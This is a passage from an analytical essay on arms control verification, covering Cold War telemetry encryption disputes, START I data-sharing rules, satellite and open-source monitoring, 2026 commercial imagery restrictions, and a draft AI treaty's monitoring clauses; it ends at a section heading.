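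The senators also worried about delay. The Soviet Union began testing a large new missile, the SS-19, in April 1973, but the United States did not raise its size in the Commission until early 1975. Senator John Glenn feared that delays would get worse under SALT II, because an administration that had spent heavily on promoting a treaty would be reluctant to report that the other side was breaking it. Muskie thought the secrecy was damaging too, because people were more likely to believe a specific accusation than the presidents' general assurances that the Commission had resolved every question satisfactorily.

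A good record in the Commission also could not rule out successful concealment. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, quotes Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". Cases reached the Commission only when the monitors had noticed something.

The defenders replied that the individual accusations were weaker than they sounded. The CIA official said that analysts could not measure the SS-19's volume with any precision until some time after its first tests. The Soviets had also never agreed to the American definition of a heavy missile, so a missile that exceeded it was not a violation. Buchheim said that in every case the United States had raised, the Soviets had stopped the practice or later information had allayed American concerns. He added that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance.

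It can be wise to wait before making an accusation. In 1975, American officials investigated signs that the Soviet Union might have used something like a laser to blind American satellites. Their analysts concluded that the satellites had observed several large fires along broken natural gas pipelines. An immediate public accusation would have been embarrassing and might have made a later, valid complaint less credible.

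Graybeal disagreed with Glenn. He thought a treaty's supporters had the strongest reason to raise doubts early, because an unanswered suspicion would "fester" and undermine the agreement. Privacy made doubts easier to raise, since officials could discuss an ambiguous object before outsiders had decided it was a violation. Buchheim thought the Soviets would tolerate almost any accusation in private but react badly to the same words in public.

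Buchheim and Graybeal were describing their own work, and outsiders could not check most of what they said. But the published cases support their claim that Soviet officials often changed what they were doing after the Americans complained. That is the main thing a monitor can hope for when no court can enforce the rules. The critics were right that the Soviet Union could try something doubtful, wait for a complaint, and stop without penalty. The Commission could not impose penalties, so any deterrent had to come from what Washington might do outside it, such as building more weapons or leaving the agreement.

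Washington soon relied on the Commission much less. Everard, a critic of the Reagan administration, argued that it heavily downplayed the Commission between 1981 and 1985. Accusations of Soviet cheating multiplied in the press over the same period, and he thought they made useful private discussion even harder.

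## From forbidding concealment to requiring disclosure

The nets and shelters of the 1970s hid objects from cameras. In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers were encrypting much of the telemetry from their missile tests, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of hiding the data. The two governments never agreed on how much encryption SALT II allowed. In START I they largely avoided the question by requiring each side to hand over almost all of its test data.

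### What telemetry reveals

Engineers rarely get a test missile back in one piece, so they rely on the telemetry it transmits in flight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a review of American accusations against Moscow, the signal usually has 40 to 60 channels for data such as acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead release. A foreign government with a receiver in range can record the same signal.

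Analysts learn most by combining channels. Force equals mass times acceleration, so if they can estimate the engine's thrust, they can use the acceleration to work out how much the missile weighs at that moment. Late in the flight, when most of the fuel is gone, much of the remaining weight is throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys.

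Some of SALT II's rules depended on a missile's weight, which a photograph does not show. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a modified missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight had changed by more than 5 percent. Most of the treaty was easier to check. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that counting missiles did not require telemetry, and that American radars, satellites, ships and aircraft also followed Soviet tests.

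### The encryption rule in SALT II

The Washington Post reported that for several years the American government forbade its own negotiators to mention telemetry, because it wanted to protect secret intelligence capabilities. During that time the negotiators were pressing for limits on deliberate concealment. A Soviet negotiator eventually brought up telemetry.

The CIA wanted a complete ban on encryption, while many in the American delegation preferred a looser rule. The Carter administration decided not to seek a complete ban, partly because negotiators thought Moscow would never accept it and partly because it would have restricted American tests as well. The United States had encrypted data from some of its own missiles, and it sometimes stored measurements in a capsule that crews recovered after the flight, which gave the other side nothing to intercept.

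The SALT II compromise allowed each side to transmit its telemetry in any form, including code, but prohibited deliberately denying telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". The treaty did not specify which telemetry channels were needed for verification.

Two Soviet tests had already shown why this might cause trouble. On 29 July and 21 December 1978, the Soviet Union heavily encrypted the data from tests of the SS-18, a large missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was the first time the encryption had covered information that would help the United States determine throw-weight. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a note saying that the treaty should ban encryption that impeded verification, "as indeed it did" on those two dates. Dobrynin accepted the note, but the Soviets would not directly acknowledge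 that such encryption would break the treaty.

According to the American government, the Soviet side agreed at the signing in Vienna in June 1979 that neither country should encrypt information about anything the treaty limited. But a staff report accompanying the treaty acknowledged that the two sides had not agreed on criteria for deciding when encryption impeded verification. Paul Warnke, one of the American negotiators, was comfortable with this. He expected the United States to notice quickly if important data disappeared, and to raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission.

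### The American charge

Soviet engineers had encoded some channels since the mid-1970s and sharply increased the practice around 1981. The actual level was classified. The Federation of American Scientists found reports ranging from 30 to 98 percent, too wide a range to be of much use to outsiders.

The encryption made another dispute harder to settle. In 1983 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile with a single warhead. It had already declared a different missile as its one new type, and it described the SS-25 as a permitted update of the SS-13, which dated from the 1960s. The American arms control agency calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet army chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The Soviets would not publish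 the specifications, so American analysts had to rely on observation and intercepted telemetry. American officials said the Soviets encrypted telemetry from the SS-25 tests more extensively than from any others.

The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that Soviet encryption violated SALT II. The White House (1985) reaffirmed this in a message to Congress on 1 February 1985. Five days later, Reagan signed a secret directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985), which found, more precisely, that the encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment since 1982.

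The distinction arose because the United States had signed SALT II but never ratified it. A government that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, and the directive treated this duty as binding until 1981. After that, the two sides had only their declared intention to respect the treaty. Much of the encryption that Washington complained about therefore happened after 1981, when, by Washington's own account, Moscow had no legal duty to avoid it. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American negotiating team, thought the timing was no coincidence. He told the Washington Post that in his "subjective view" the Soviets had encrypted more once the United States made clear that it would not ratify.

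### Which data did Washington need?

The Reagan administration hesitated for months before raising the matter in the Commission, reportedly because it did not want to lend legitimacy to an unratified treaty. When it did so in 1983, the Soviets replied that their encryption did not impede verification. According to officials who spoke privately to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets also said they could discuss the matter if the United States indicated which channels it needed. The United States answered that the Soviets already knew and that further discussion was unnecessary.

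Under the rule, whether encryption broke the treaty depended on what American analysts needed, which only the American government knew for certain. To prove a violation, Washington would have had to explain which data it was missing and why its other sources could not replace them. This would have told the Soviets a good deal about American intelligence, including which channels they could encrypt without causing much difficulty. But without such an explanation, the Soviets could go on saying they had hidden nothing important. A claimants' association that accused a benefits agency of masking could face the same problem, because naming the patterns it relied on would tell the agency what to alter.

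In *SALT Shakers*, Miller (1985), who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the problem to the negotiations. He wrote that more specific limits would have required the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities, and that both governments had wanted to keep the right to encrypt.

The Federation of American Scientists thought the United States should name the channels. It argued that if the Soviets were already blocking them, confirming their importance would reveal little more, and naming them would put pressure on Moscow. This seems right for the data the Soviets had encrypted on the two dates in Vance's note, since they could look up what they had hidden. A complete list would have been riskier, because the Soviets could also have learned from what it left out.

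Independent observers were unsure whether the Soviets had broken the rule. The federation wrote that "few, if any" of the administration's charges could be proven. It still considered the United States "probably justified" in alleging a violation in this case, because the encryption impeded verification from the American point of view, but added that the Soviets might in good faith see the matter differently. Miller found the change in Soviet behaviour unmistakable but the standard for judging it too vague.

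Miller also thought this should be one of the easier disputes to settle. The Soviets could not undo the test of a forbidden missile, but they could send the data from their next test unencrypted. But by July 1985 they were refusing to discuss such matters in the Commission because the United States had not ratified the treaty. The dispute was still unresolved the following year, when Reagan announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits. He mentioned two Soviet violations, encryption and the SS-25.

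### START I and the duty to share test data

In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists suggested banning the encryption of telemetry, though it expected both countries' armed forces to hate the idea. START I, signed in July 1991, came close to such a ban. Under Article X of the treaty, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, a side testing a long-range missile had to broadcast all measurements made on board. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam that foreign receivers would miss, or store the data in a capsule instead.

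Each side was now entitled to nearly every channel, so it didn't have to show that a missing one mattered or reveal which data its analysts found most useful.

The treaty also required each side to give the other side recordings of every test. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an annex to START I, set a deadline of 65 days after the flight. To make the recordings usable, each side had to demonstrate its playback equipment, let the other side acquire it, and explain how the data were arranged. It had to name only the measurements needed to work out the missile's acceleration and the times when its stages and warheads separated, and explain how to convert those measurements into physical values. In 1983 Washington had refused to tell Moscow which data it needed, but in 1991 the two governments put a short list of essential measurements into a treaty.

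START I let each side choose what to measure, so a government could in principle have put fewer instruments on its missiles and had less to share. The protocol reduced this risk by requiring an acceleration profile for every test. The profile had to include at least five readings a second, normally accurate to within 0.1 metres per second squared. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary, a side that had taken no relevant measurements would still have to provide a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

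There were exceptions. Each side could encrypt data or store them on board in up to eleven tests a year, and a test in which it did both counted twice. The protocol kept these exceptions narrow:

- On-board storage generally applied only to the part of re-entry when hot, electrically charged gas around a warhead blocks radio signals. The United States could use it throughout tests of the Minuteman II, which already stored its warhead data this way and would have been expensive to redesign.
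- Encryption was limited to retired and former types of missile, plus two tests a year of one existing type. It could cover only the front section, after this had separated from the rest of the missile. Neither side could encrypt data about the main stages or the mechanism that released the warheads.

A government might also doctor a recording before handing it over. So a warhead that stored data during the radio blackout had to broadcast its measurements before and after the blackout, where possible. The other side could then check the recording against the parts it had intercepted.

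START I did not enter into force until December 1994, but both governments said they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming telemetry 120 days after signing it. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, another annex to the treaty, barred the side that received the recordings from releasing them to the public unless both sides agreed.

### Less disclosure under New START

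New START required far less. Under its telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the two sides had to agree how much to share before any exchange. A government that planned to share telemetry from a launch had to announce the radio frequencies in advance and leave the data unencrypted. On other launches, it could use "any method of denying access" to the signal. The annex excluded data from warheads and did not require an acceleration profile.

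The Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012), the body that ran the treaty, decided that each side would share data from one launch made in 2011. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, thought that agreeing on only one exchange a year set a bad precedent for the next year's negotiations. It also expected Russia to share data from tests of ageing missiles and withhold data on new ones. The annex allowed this because each side could choose which launches to offer.

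The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributed the weaker rule partly to Russia's objections during the negotiations. Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry because it was building new missiles and the United States was not. Requiring both countries to share it would have revealed much more about Russia's plans than about America's. The data were also less necessary under New START, which did not limit throw-weight and let inspectors count the warheads on deployed missiles directly.

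### Making weapons easier to count

SALT II and START I also influenced how the two sides built and arranged their weapons, so that satellites could count them more easily.

Counting rules, such as SALT II's rule for multiple-warhead launchers, let a monitor infer what it could not see. Under a similar rule in the treaty, if a cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of its type counted as long-range. The treaty also counted all the ICBM launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards the limit on multiple-warhead weapons, so monitors did not need to work out what each silo there contained. These rules could overstate a country's forces, but they left less to argue about.

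A government that did not want an aircraft to count as a bomber had to make it visibly different. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites that showed whether the aircraft could do the restricted job. A missing bomb bay would be one obvious example. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the Soviet Union promised to give such features to 31 tankers based on one of its bombers. For some existing bombers, the treaty required only an outward difference between those that carried long-range cruise missiles and those that did not. This was probably cheaper, but a visible mark is weaker evidence than the absence of a part the aircraft would need for the restricted job.

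The treaty also required new or substantially altered launchers for multiple-warhead missiles to look different from launchers for single-warhead ones. Silo designers therefore had to consider how their silos would look to a foreign analyst. The rule did not apply to construction programmes already under way.

START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and forbade either side to test or deploy it with more. Inspectors could examine deployed missiles to check the number. The treaty normally confined truck-mounted missiles to restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. It also limited the number of garages there, so that they could not hold more launchers than a side had declared. Without this rule, spare garages could have hidden extra missiles, or at least made analysts suspect that they did.

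Each missile for a mobile launcher also had a unique identifier, similar to a serial number. Identifiers were mainly useful to inspectors, who could get close enough to read them. Two missiles with the same identifier, or one with none, would be evidence of a violation even if nobody knew how many missiles the country had in total.

### Opening the roofs

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the two sides to uncover certain missiles when asked. This requirement applied to bases for truck-mounted missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, such as the SS-25. The treaty did not limit these missiles, but the Soviet Union could have used their garages to hide the shorter-range SS-20, which the treaty banned.

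After a request, the host had six hours to open the roofs of the garages and bring the missiles outside on their launchers. It had to leave everything in place until twelve hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to take pictures. Each side could make six requests a year. The arrangement would end when START I entered into force, or after three years at the latest. It lapsed under the three-year limit in 1991, more than three years before START I replaced it.

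START I allowed seven display requests a year and extended them to missiles on trains and to bombers. The host had to begin the display within twelve hours of a request and continue it until eighteen hours after the request. The host could leave an aircraft under cover if maintenance or operations made it hard to move, but had to identify that aircraft to the other side. The monitor could not choose the same site more than twice a year.

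A single request could cover no more than 10 percent of a country's truck-mounted launchers, so a monitor that used all seven requests on them could see at most 70 percent in a year. But the monitored country could not know in advance which bases the monitor would choose. Keeping an undeclared missile at any of them was therefore risky, though twelve hours might have been long enough to move one.

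Either government could also suspend inspections and requested displays if it dispersed its forces for operational reasons, as it might in a crisis. START I set no limit on how often or for how long. The duty to open a roof therefore helped build confidence in peacetime but offered little protection against a government preparing for war.

### Counting missiles without inspectors

By the time New START neared its end, Russia had suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) therefore proposed an interim agreement that would rely on "cooperative technical means". Satellites would do most of the monitoring, and each government would help by exposing its weapons to them. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the proposal, presents it as an update of SALT II's approach, using much better satellites. The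 two sides would keep New START's limits, resume their data exchanges and promise again not to interfere with each other's monitoring.

A modern satellite can easily find a silo but cannot see inside when the door is closed. Under the proposal, the host would open silo doors while satellites passed overhead, so the monitor could see which silos held missiles. Truck-mounted launchers and bombers might carry markings large enough to read from space, which would serve some of the same purposes as the identifiers inspectors used under START I. Radar satellites could help identify and count bombers, and might also detect unusual traffic around weapons stores.

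Warheads would be harder to count. One option is a counting rule that assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, much as New START counted every nuclear bomber as carrying one warhead. The two sides could also uncover the front ends of missiles during a satellite pass so the monitor could count the re-entry vehicles inside. This would address a problem that SALT I left unsolved.

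The agreement could be a treaty or an informal arrangement, and its designers hoped that an informal version might attract other nuclear states, including China. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggested that a government could act without a partner by announcing a limit on its own silo-based missiles and publishing a procedure for using commercial satellites to check compliance.

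The Federation of American Scientists expects an agreement based entirely on satellites to be easier to negotiate than one with inspections, and to make cheating more expensive, but acknowledges that it would leave some uncertainty. A satellite could not confirm whether the objects on an uncovered missile were nuclear warheads or decoys, so the count would give only an upper limit. A missile displaying three objects could carry three warheads or fewer. Even that limit would hold only during the satellite's pass, since crews could add warheads after closing the silo. Telling a warhead from a decoy would probably require bringing a radiation detector close to the missile, and the proposal is meant to avoid such visits.

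## Monitoring by the public, and who can switch it off

UNIDIR has suggested that outsiders could check a government's silos using commercial satellites, which relies on a market that did not exist in 1972. In open-source verification, people outside government use publicly or commercially available evidence to check compliance. They often use the same sort of images as national technical means, but different people own the cameras, see the results and are responsible for mistakes.

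### Public technical means

Governments run their own reconnaissance satellites and keep most of the pictures secret. Independent analysts usually buy pictures from companies, whose other customers may want to count cars in supermarket car parks or estimate a harvest. If the licence allows it, analysts can publish the pictures with their conclusions, so anyone who disagrees can look at the same evidence.

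Mistakes also have different consequences for intelligence analysts and independent ones. An intelligence analyst who misreads a picture answers to superiors and perhaps to a congressional committee, and the public may never hear about it. An independent analyst mainly risks their reputation. In *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues considered publishing faulty conclusions the biggest risk for independent groups, because it can discredit both them and the people who relied on them. This gives independent analysts a reason to be careful, but nobody can make them correct an error.

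The same article credits the term "public technical means" to Christopher Stubbs of Harvard and Sidney Drell of Stanford, who used it in 2013 for the monitoring tools becoming available outside government. Ulrich and colleagues pointed out that people who use these tools are only monitoring, because the states party to an agreement judge compliance. But by publishing what they find, outsiders can make it harder for governments to avoid that judgement.

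Public access to satellite pictures improved slowly. From the 1970s, researchers could use pictures from civilian government satellites such as the American Landsat and later the French SPOT. ABC News used SPOT pictures to confirm the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Private companies began launching satellites in the 1990s, but high costs kept their number small until launches became cheaper, according to two political scientists writing for Good Authority.

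### The silo fields in China

In 2021, independent analysts found several fields of missile silos that China had not announced. The search began when Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists saw a short clip of a military exercise on Chinese state media. Korda (2026) describes in *Eyes in the Sky* how his colleague Kristensen matched the clip to commercial satellite images to find where the exercise took place. The site was a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where crews were building new types of silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts.

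The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the silos from satellites, much as the Soviets had said the Minuteman shelters did. But the domes were so distinctive that analysts could look for them elsewhere. Within a month, Korda and other researchers had found three more fields in northern China, with room for 320 silos. That was more than twice as many as Russia had in operation and only about 130 fewer than the United States had.

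The researchers had counted silos under construction, not missiles. The nuclear weapons expert James Acton suggested that China might be planning a "shell game", leaving some silos empty so that an adversary would not know which held missiles and would have to target them all. In that case, the new force could be much smaller than 320 missiles. Korda took the silos as a sign that China's arsenal was growing exponentially, which is plausible, but a count of silos cannot establish it. The pictures also could not show whether Beijing had wanted outsiders to find the sites.

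US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, soon all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. The command had better sources than any think tank, so this is good evidence that the silos were real, though not of how many missiles China meant to put in them. Five years later, Korda still put the number of new silos at 320.

Good Authority suggested that Strategic Command had probably known about the silos for some time and had kept quiet to protect its sources. Once outsiders had published pictures, it could confirm the finding without revealing anything about its own satellites. In the telemetry dispute, Washington had no such public evidence and was reluctant to say which data it was missing. But governments lose some control over timing when anyone can publish, and public accusations can push leaders towards confrontation, which the Standing Consultative Commission's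 privacy was meant to avoid.

No treaty limited these silos, and China had not promised to leave them uncovered, so the researchers were not checking compliance. The case shows that outsiders can find large objects a government would prefer not to disclose. It is weaker evidence that they could catch a government cheating on a numerical limit, because the cheating might involve only a few extra missiles.

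### What the pictures can show

In 2010, the best pictures that most independent analysts could afford had a resolution of about one metre, enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to identify its type. By July 2026, according to Korda, several companies were offering 25 centimetres or better, which is enough to see people. He also wrote that companies with larger fleets could photograph the entire globe every day at 50 centimetres. This may be an overstatement. No other company photographs as much of the world as often as Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, and *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes its fleet as able to photograph most of the world's land once a day, at a mixture of high and medium resolution.

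Radar satellites can also image the ground through cloud and at night. If a satellite repeats its path, analysts can compare two radar images and detect very small changes on the ground. An ordinary photograph may show only that a road leads into a military site, while the radar comparison shows that something, perhaps heavy vehicles, has disturbed the road's surface. A monitor might use such signs of traffic to decide where to look more closely.

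Few people outside government have had a chance to learn how to interpret these pictures. Korda, who taught himself, wrote that it can take years to know where to look and what to look for, and that pictures can cost more than an individual researcher can afford. He worried that untrained analysts would spread false conclusions, and that doctored pictures would make the problem worse.

Good estimates are still possible without secret information. In 2010, Kristensen and Robert S. Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads in the American stockpile when the government released the actual figure, 5,113. But they had used budgets and other official documents as well as pictures, and the United States publishes far more of these documents than China does, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well anyone can count Chinese warheads.

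### Planet's restrictions in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. That day, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Donald Trump denied that the United States was involved. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), journalists used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and used videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk missile. By early April, many news organizations had reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

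Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had objected that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". His department was investigating a strike that its own forces had probably carried out, which was an obvious reason for an independent check.

Planet supplied many of the pictures in the early coverage. On 6 March, it began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. A few days later, it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. It said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the pictures to target allied personnel and civilians. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Planet had consulted experts in and outside government, but that a spokesperson said no government had required the change.

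On 4 April, Planet began withholding the pictures indefinitely, and applied the policy to everything it had collected since 8 or 9 March. This time, it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures "voluntarily". Planet would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. It expected the policy to last until the conflict ended, according to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026).

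Vantor, the other large American provider, also restricted access but said it was following its own long-standing policies. In March it promised not to delay pictures of Iran for journalists in its news programme, although it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. CJR reported that Vantor soon stopped its occasional public releases from the Gulf as well.

Planet probably never lifted the restrictions completely. On 5 July the trade publication SatNews reported that Planet had quietly reopened its Middle East archive, but quoted no statement from the company. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran two days later. In November, Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with satellite pictures, and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote about the restrictions in the New York Times. According to Militarnyi's summary of their article, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies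 to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), Planet had by then restored only partial access.

Some delay had a reasonable military justification, because a fresh picture of a base can help an enemy aim at it. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted this argument but told CJR that a two-week delay would have been enough. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing disclosures. His guess is unconfirmed, but early pictures had shown more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where it is harder to see how they protected American troops.

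### Working without the pictures

The loss was greatest in the first few days after an attack. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours matter most because the parties are still disputing what happened. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public evidence, said that without recent pictures its researchers had to qualify their findings more carefully. Planet's daily pictures had also helped Bellingcat find new stories and follow ships that hid their location. The loss there is difficult to measure because investigators can't list the events they failed to notice.

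Investigators did find substitutes. Some bought pictures from the European company Airbus, at a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Others used free pictures from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Bellingcat mapped damage in Iran and the Gulf with radar data from a Copernicus satellite, and Reuters used the programme's pictures to identify a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal.

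The free pictures are much coarser. Sentinel-2, the programme's optical satellite, has a resolution of 10 metres at its sharpest, so each pixel covers 1,600 times as much ground as one in a 25-centimetre picture. Careful analysis can sometimes make up for this. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Internazionale, 2026) quotes a journalist at The Economist who found that Copernicus occasionally yielded information equivalent to that from sharper commercial pictures. But coarse pictures make it hard to tell what kind of building an attack destroyed or which weapon was used. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the restrictions made both harder to establish, with consequences for war-crimes investigations and for monitoring Iran's nuclear programme.

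Because of the blackout, The Washington Post used images released by Iran to check the American government's account of the damage. Iran had published more than a hundred images of strikes that it claimed had hit facilities used by the United States and its partners. To test whether the images were genuine, the reporters compared them with the last high-resolution pictures available from Planet and with coarser ones from Copernicus. They identified 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The comparison reduced the risk of relying on forged images, but Iran still chose which sites to show. Older Planet pictures showed ten damaged structures that did not appear in the Iranian images.

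Iran's armed forces probably lost less access to satellite pictures than the journalists did. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from American companies, and several news outlets reported that Iran received imagery from China and targeting data from Russia. In May, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite pictures. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors had quickly offered pictures of the places American companies no longer covered. The US government could still use its own reconnaissance satellites to see what it had asked companies to withhold from others.

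European pictures were also restricted. In October, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) reported that Copernicus pictures of those areas were arriving 24 hours late. Bellingcat had compared when the satellites took each picture with when users could download it, and found that the delays began on 28 March. They had apparently gone on for seven months without any public announcement. These findings suggest that Antoine Rostand, the president of the French analysis company Kayrros, was wrong when he said in May that Copernicus was still operating without restrictions (Antena 3, *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman*, 2026).

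Washington had also asked the EU on 26 May to delay Copernicus pictures of the Gulf. On 13 July, the EU Council agreed to a 24-hour delay to stop anyone from using the pictures to threaten the interests of the EU or its allies, according to The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf*. The EU published the decision in its official journal and later withdrew it. On 5 November, the European Commission confirmed that restrictions existed but did not name the areas or give an end date. The Commission said such measures remain unpublished unless the Council decides otherwise, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). A 24-hour delay does much less harm than an indefinite hold, but a secret delay can mislead investigators, who may mistake a missing picture for a fault or a gap in coverage.

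### Government powers over commercial pictures

Since 1992, American companies have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to operate imaging satellites. The licence lets the government order a company to withhold pictures for reasons of national security, a power known as "shutter control". Because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it is hard to challenge under the constitutional protection of the press.

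According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power, but it has achieved the same result in other ways. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. In 2026 it could not have bought the world's supply of commercial satellite images, but the American companies still removed the pictures that most journalists relied on after receiving a request.

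In a 2020 update to the rules, the government promised that restrictions would cover only the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold on a whole region seems hard to reconcile with that promise. But the promise concerns restrictions the government imposes, and Washington had asked the companies to act voluntarily. Washington may therefore have avoided the one legal limit meant to protect the public's access.

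Planet could in principle have refused, but Ballinger pointed out that the US government is the largest customer of these companies, and defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. A company in that position has reasons to agree without being ordered to. The government may soon have more leverage, since the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

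A government that does not want to be photographed can also go to the satellite companies directly. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit the distribution of pictures of its territory, because it feared that Russia would exploit them. The invasion gave Ukraine a strong reason, but a government hiding a treaty violation could ask for the same arrangement and give the same reason.

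### Whether the treaty clauses could apply

New START expired 23 days before the war with Iran began, but its non-interference clause would hardly have protected the public's access to satellite pictures. The American government asked an American company to withhold pictures from newspapers, and the clause only barred it from interfering with Russia's satellites.

A commercial satellite might still count as national technical means. The 1972 clause protects the means a government has "at its disposal", and does not require the government to own them. If the United States hired a commercial satellite to count Russian silos, it could argue that Russia must not jam it. Russia could answer that a private satellite serving many customers is not "national". No government appears to have tested the argument, and the treaties do not define the term, so either reading is possible.

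The argument is weaker if a government only buys pictures and does not control the satellite. In 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures that the US government had bought. Ukraine could use the pictures only as long as the United States allowed it, so it is hard to say that the satellites were ever at Ukraine's disposal.

Even on the broadest reading, the clause would protect a satellite only while it was working for a government that had signed the treaty. Journalists and think tanks are not parties, so no one owes them a duty not to interfere. A delegation agreement that copied the 1972 wording would leave outside monitors unprotected too. If two benefits agencies promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, a claimants' association would not be protected unless the agreement also gave it rights.

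In 2026, the public's access to satellite pictures depended mostly on no single government controlling every satellite. When American companies stopped selling pictures, Airbus and others still offered them. But investigators had to pay for many of them, and the Copernicus delays showed that governments can coordinate. Common Space, a nonprofit co-founded by a former project manager at Vantor's predecessor, wants to launch a satellite, independent of government funding, for journalists and humanitarian groups. It would still have to raise the capital, prevent armed forces from misusing the pictures, and find a country outside American control willing to license the satellite.

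## Whether the analogy holds from missiles to organizations

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that copies the 1972 satellite clauses almost word for word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task until it can be done safely. The draft is the closest existing attempt to apply the satellite clauses to AI, but it does not limit what organizations may hand over to AI systems.

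### The 1972 clauses in a draft AI treaty

Article X of the draft repeats the right to monitor by national technical means in a manner consistent with international law, the duty not to interfere with that monitoring, and the ban on deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed this language from the ABM Treaty.

They left out the exemption for current construction and assembly practices. A company that has always kept its computers in a windowless building would therefore have to argue that it was not hiding them deliberately. They also kept the word "deliberate", which New START had dropped, so a monitor would again have to show that somebody meant to hide something.

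The draft defines national technical means, which the two superpowers never did, and includes satellites, aircraft, thermal images, signals and "cyber" capabilities. A satellite takes pictures without touching anything on the ground, but cyber collection usually means getting into somebody else's computers. Read literally, the clause could forbid a government from helping a company remove a foreign intelligence service's software from the company's network. The condition about international law might prevent this, but states disagree about when that law allows hacking. Including cyber capabilities is understandable, because much of what an AI developer does is visible only inside its computers.

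The draft's main limits are on chips and training. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (basic arithmetic steps), slightly fewer than developers used for leading models in 2025. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check how it was being used. People could keep using existing models, so a benefits agency could have one decide all its appeals without breaking the treaty.

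Scher and colleagues did not think national technical means alone would detect every dangerous violation. Their draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, which gives private individuals rights that the 1972 clauses did not. It also allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites.

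### What remote monitoring of AI can find

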